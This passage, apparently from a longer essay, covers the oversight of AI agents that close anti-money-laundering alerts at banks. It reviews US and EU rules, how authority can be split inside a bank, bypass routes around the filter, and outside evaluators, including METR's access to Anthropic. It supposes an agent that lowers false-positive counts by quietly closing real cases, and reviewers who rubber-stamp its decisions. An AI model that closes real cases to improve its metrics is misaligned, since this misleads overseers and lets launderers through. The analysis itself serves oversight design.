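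The theory's argument against close supervision applies poorly to AI agents. In the model, a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into investigating. An AI agent presumably searches the records just as thoroughly whether or not a person may overrule it, so a bank gives up little by keeping that right. However, Aghion and Tirole also show that a superior has less reason to inform herself once she has given the decision away, and analysts at a bank that lets an agent close alerts may likewise stop learning what ordinary alerts look like.

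### US guidance that leaves out agents

From 2011, US banks could use federal guidance on model risk to decide who should build, test and approve an automated filter. On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance and withdrew a 2021 statement on how it applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

The new guidance covers complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, but not fixed rules without such a basis. The agencies also left out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance.

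A single alert can pass through all three kinds of filter. For example, a simple rule flags ten cash deposits within 15 days, a statistical model ranks the resulting alert, and an agent then closes it. The guidance covers the statistical model but not the agent, and probably not the rule. A bank that validated only what the guidance covers would check only the model that ranks the alert.

Even that check is optional, because the agencies wrote that ignoring the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. First National Bank of Omaha, which uses agents for sanctions alerts, is only just above that size.

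Regulators have a decent argument for waiting. If a vendor swaps the language model every few months, detailed rules about validating one version may be out of date before a bank has finished applying them. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that definitive guidance may be impractical but insists that banks must still confront the risks. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, by contrast, complains that bankers now have to sort out the problems of agentic AI themselves. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies.

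The three agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The Daily Record (2026) described the request as still planned in June, as did *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), which the consultancy CRA published on July 9. The request had apparently not appeared by early December. Such a request collects opinions and imposes no rules, so even if the agencies had issued it, banks would still have had to wait for any requirements.

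Bank examiners have moved faster than the rule-writers. In September 2026 the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect a bank's AI. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks (Pape 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

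On November 4 the OCC followed with a framework for its own examiners, meant mainly for generative and agentic systems. (Since an executive order that autumn, the OCC has called AI "super intelligence".) OCC (2026) suggests that controls should depend much more on what happens if a system fails than on how sophisticated it is. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a simple agent that closes alerts needs more control than an advanced one that writes summaries for investigators.

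Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what an examiner might look for. Senior managers could name an accountable executive and an owner for each use, keep a complete inventory, and require approval at important stages. Monitoring may cover not only average performance but also rare events that could cause serious harm, which is the right approach to missed money launderers.

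The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human control. "Human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person approves an output before anyone uses it. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. When an agent closes alerts by itself, the bank can have only the second kind. If the agent closes 100,000 alerts a month, one full-time employee monitoring them would have less than six seconds for each. In practice, this person can stop the agent or change its instructions but can't correct individual decisions.

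The OCC framework creates no enforceable standards, and most of its advice describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. An examiner can ask who owns the agent that closes alerts, but a bank without a good answer has not broken any rule in the framework.

### No duty to record why a case was closed

In October 2025, FinCEN and four other federal agencies said that banks do not have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), which matters a lot to anyone who audits a filter. FinCEN had encouraged such records since 2006 without requiring them, and now says that a short statement is usually enough for a bank that chooses to keep them (FinCEN, 2025).

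This saves work, though perhaps less than expected. The nineteen large banks in the 2017 survey reviewed roughly 15 million alerts that did not lead to a report. If analysts had spent five minutes writing a note on each, the notes would have taken about 1.3 million hours and cost $64 million at $50 an hour, which is less than 3 percent of what the banks spent on anti-money-laundering work.

The effect on analysts' behaviour may be more valuable. If an analyst has to write a page to close an alert but can escalate it with one click, escalating is easier, so reducing the paperwork removes one cause of needless escalation.

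But the bank also loses evidence. Without a record of what the analyst saw and why the alert looked innocent, an auditor can't tell a reasonable decision from a careless one, and the bank can't defend itself if the customer turns out to be a launderer. Takáts's theory of defensive filing depends partly on the assumption that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew. That assumption becomes more accurate when a bank stops keeping notes, which gives its analysts more reason to report everything.

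The case for keeping records is much stronger when an agent closes the alert. An agent can save the data it saw and its stated reasons at almost no cost, and a bank that doesn't keep them loses the material for most audits. FinCEN's answer allows a bank to keep as many records as it likes. The bank still has a general duty to have controls reasonably designed to find suspicious activity, and it will find it hard to show that an agent meets that standard without records of the agent's decisions.

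Under another of the October answers, banks do not have to separately review a customer after filing a SAR, provided their ordinary controls are reasonably designed to catch continuing activity. If a bank suppresses repeat alerts for 90 days, as U.S. Bank did, and also skips the follow-up review, it might go three months without looking at a customer it has already reported.

### Which failures would count

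In April 2026, FinCEN proposed to "fundamentally" reform the programme rules, which would change what banks have to answer for. Three banking agencies proposed matching rules at the same time, and the Federal Reserve joined them in July. The Federal Reserve's proposal would focus supervision and enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as in line with the other agencies' proposals. FinCEN would also count effective use of AI monitoring tools in a bank's favour.

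Public comments on FinCEN's version were due by June 9. The rules were still proposals in late October. If the final version keeps FinCEN's timetable, banks will have 12 months after it is issued before it takes effect.

The plan should appeal to anyone worried about defensive filing, because analysts can close doubtful alerts with less fear if the bank expects a penalty only for a broken system. Banks and others had already asked for something similar. Many of the 111 comments FinCEN received on an earlier consultation in 2020 supported judging programmes by whether they were effective and reasonably designed. Commenters also complained that unclear or inconsistent demands from examiners made it hard to decide where to put resources.

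The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank formally, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She was concerned about oversight of risks that AI makes worse, and the policies she named are separate from FinCEN's proposal. Her objection still applies to the proposal to some extent, because a small failure that an examiner may not pursue today can be the first sign of a large one.

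With an AI agent, it is also hard to tell isolated failures from systemic ones by looking at individual files. A mistake in an agent's instructions affects every customer whose alert looks similar, while a tired analyst's mistake usually affects only one. In the previous section's audit example, the agent missed an estimated 600 cases in a month. Each might look like a debatable decision about one person, but about 200 had a common cause, the agent's weakness with new products. Regulators could see that pattern only if somebody sampled closed alerts and kept the records.

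Giving banks credit for using AI has a similar weakness. A bank can easily show that it bought an agent and that the agent cut the number of false positives, but showing that the agent didn't do so by closing real cases takes much more work. If examiners accept the purchase and the lower count as proof of "effective" use, they will reward filters that hold back too much.

Regulators still impose large penalties. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations. The fine was FinCEN's largest against a broker-dealer and its second against UBS Financial Services.

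US law also limits how far a bank can shift responsibility to a vendor or a machine. Since 2021 it has required that responsibility for establishing, maintaining and enforcing an anti-money-laundering programme remain with persons in the United States whom regulators can reach, and that those persons carry out the work. Congress was probably thinking more of offshore compliance centres than of software, and the law doesn't specify how many decisions those persons may leave to an agent. But a bank could hardly argue that its agent, or the company that built the underlying model, had taken over the duty.

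### When EU law requires a person

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes much further than US guidance on human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. The Act also requires those people to stay aware of automation bias. A company that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

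A bank's filter for money-laundering alerts is probably not high-risk under the Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include banks' checks for laundering. The list does include judging a person's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, so a filter that also feeds into loan decisions could still be high-risk. The list also covers several uses by law enforcement, but the Act's preamble says that systems used by financial intelligence units, the government offices that receive banks' reports, should not count as law-enforcement systems when they analyse information under anti-money-laundering law.

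Even banks with high-risk systems have more time to comply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Banks therefore face the earlier deadline.

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation of 2024 is more directly relevant. It applies from July 10, 2027, and expressly lets banks make decisions through automated processes and AI systems, on three conditions:

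- The systems may use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's rules on customer checks.
- A decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to increase or reduce the checks on a customer needs "meaningful human intervention".
- The customer can get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a report of suspicion.

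Closing an alert isn't on the list of decisions that need a person, so an agent can apparently do it without human intervention. If the agent also lowers the customer's risk rating, so that the bank checks the customer less in future, that step needs human intervention.

The regulation therefore protects customers from an agent that flags too many cases far better than it protects the public from one that flags too few. This is understandable, since a customer who loses an account has rights and a grievance. But a bank could still meet the EU's conditions with an agent that misses half of the real cases.

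The word "meaningful" also raises the problem that Aghion and Tirole described. An employee who approves whatever the agent recommends has the formal authority the law requires but no real authority. The regulation sets no minimum for how much the employee must read. A bank could test whether its reviewers intervene meaningfully by giving them some wrong recommendations and counting how many they reject.

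### Dividing the power

If one manager sets the threshold, pays for the reviews and judges the results, nobody else learns when the filter holds back too many cases. US law has partly addressed this problem for financial institutions since the Patriot Act of 2001, which made anti-money-laundering programmes compulsory. These programmes must include at least internal controls, a designated compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit function. The independent audit separates the people who run the filter from those who test it, but it does not protect the filter from budget pressure, which caused most of the trouble at U.S. Bank and TD Bank.

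A bank could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Owner | Check on the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and instructions | Compliance officer | Auditors estimate misses and needless escalations |
| Money for reviews | Senior management | Board sees what the next reviews would find |
| Changes to the model or prompt | Named owner of the agent | Compliance officer sees replayed cases first |
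| Sample of closed cases | Internal audit | Outside examiner can draw another sample |

The division between threshold and budget is the hardest to keep. In the earlier ranking of 1,000 alerts, the compliance officer would set the threshold at the 400th. If senior management pays for only 200 reviews, it has overruled the officer without discussing the threshold. It saves $10,000 but causes $16,000 in expected losses, because eight real cases go unread. The bank can't always avoid such a shortage, but it can have whoever sets the budget sign a statement that 200 alerts above the threshold will go unreviewed and that about eight probably deserve attention. This makes the person with real authority over those alerts formally responsible for them.

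Having too many owners can be as bad as having only one. Aghion and Tirole point out that a subordinate gains real authority when several superiors share the power to intervene, especially if they all have to agree. Each superior has less to gain from stepping in, and any of them can block a correction. If the compliance officer, the technology department and the vendor all have to approve a change to a faulty agent, the agent will keep closing alerts until they agree.

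It therefore makes sense to require more signatures for a change that closes more cases than for one that escalates more. Any one of the owners should be able to stop automatic closure for a type of alert, and two should have to agree before it starts again. TD Bank had the opposite rule in practice: staff could remove high-risk countries from the bank's list but not add any. But if adding escalations is always easier than removing them, reviewers will eventually have more than they can handle, so the bank needs a fixed date on which it considers removing the additions that found nothing.

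Whoever approves a change also needs enough information to judge it. Suppose a rule-tuning agent proposes 30 changes a week and the compliance officer has an hour to review them. That is two minutes each, enough to read the agent's justification but not to check it. The officer would do better to automatically approve changes that affect very few cases and spend the hour on the three or four that would close the most cases.

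Aghion and Tirole describe a partial form of delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse the decision afterwards at some cost. She reverses it only when letting it stand would lose more than that. This arrangement suits closed alerts, because reopening and reviewing one costs only about $50. It works much less well once the money has left the bank, so payments that can't be recalled should be reviewed beforehand.

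Someone also has to answer personally for the policy, as U.S. Bank's Michael LaFontaine eventually did. A named owner who is blamed for every miss and never for a wasted review has the same one-sided incentive as a bank that fears fines, and will tell the agent to escalate nearly everything. The bank should judge the owner on both misses and wasted reviews, and on whether they passed on bad news. It should be lenient when a miss results from a documented threshold that looked right at the time.

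### Routes around the filter

Even when a bank divides the power well, a blind spot in the agent can persist if every case has to pass through the agent first. Some cases should go straight to a person, such as tips from branch staff, police inquiries and warnings from other banks, because they draw on information the agent may not have. They also help the bank check the filter, since some will concern customers whose alerts the agent had already closed.

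A route bypasses the filter only if the filter can't close the cases that come through it. If a company advertises an address for urgent concerns but has the same agent sort the messages, the address isn't a bypass. The bank should also set aside a small share of review time for cases that arrive through a bypass, because otherwise they will join the end of a queue that the agent has ranked.

Escalations also have to reach somebody who has no reason to ignore them. Employees at TD Bank repeatedly reported the gap in its monitoring, but they reported it to executives who had to keep spending flat. A second route to internal audit or the board might have worked better, though only if the people there had the power to order a change.

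Customers also need a way to reach a person, at least when the bank has acted against them. Banks were long nervous about such conversations because they are not allowed to reveal that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists. In a joint statement on September 2, 2026, summarised by Morrison Foerster, the federal agencies said that a bank may tell a customer that an account restriction may relate to suspected fraud, and may ask about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money. A market trader whose deposits look strange can then explain them to an employee. These conversations help correct false positives, but they don't help find suspicious activity that was missed.

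Anyone who learns about a bypass can misuse it. If every message from a member of the public got an immediate human review, a launderer could flood the team with false tips. To limit this, the bank can rank sources by how often their tips have proved useful. When too many tips arrive, it can review a random sample, which the agent should not select.

### Examiners inside the company

Outside examiners have no budget to protect or threshold to defend, but if they rely on what managers choose to present, they also see only filtered information. U.S. Bank and TD Bank both kept their examiners poorly informed. U.S. Bank's officials avoided mentioning the alert caps to the OCC. TD told the OCC that it monitored Zelle payments with certain scenarios, but those scenarios could catch almost nothing.

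AI companies have begun to try giving outside evaluators closer access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto what they report, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

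In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this raises the outsider's chance of being informed without giving the outsider the right to decide. That access is valuable because an outsider who can look through a company's systems doesn't have to depend on its summaries, and may notice a type of case that nobody thought to mention. The right to publish also makes the outsider's findings harder for the company to ignore.

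However, the comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look better than it is. Bank examiners have a legal right to access, and their agencies can impose penalties. METR's staff have access because Anthropic granted it, so they may have reason to avoid a conflict that could end it. Both groups may also come to share their hosts' views after months of attending meetings with them.

Examiners can also do harm by using the wrong measure. In 2004 FinCEN kept hearing of examiners who compared banks by their number of SARs, which rewarded those that filed the most. An examiner who praised banks for low false-positive rates would encourage them to filter out more alerts.

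The most useful power an outside examiner of a filter can have is to choose closed cases at random and read the full records without going through the company's staff. The examiner doesn't need a permanent office in the building to do this. Ruling out a break-even miss rate for one type of alert takes 120 clean reviews, which would cost $6,000 at $50 per review.
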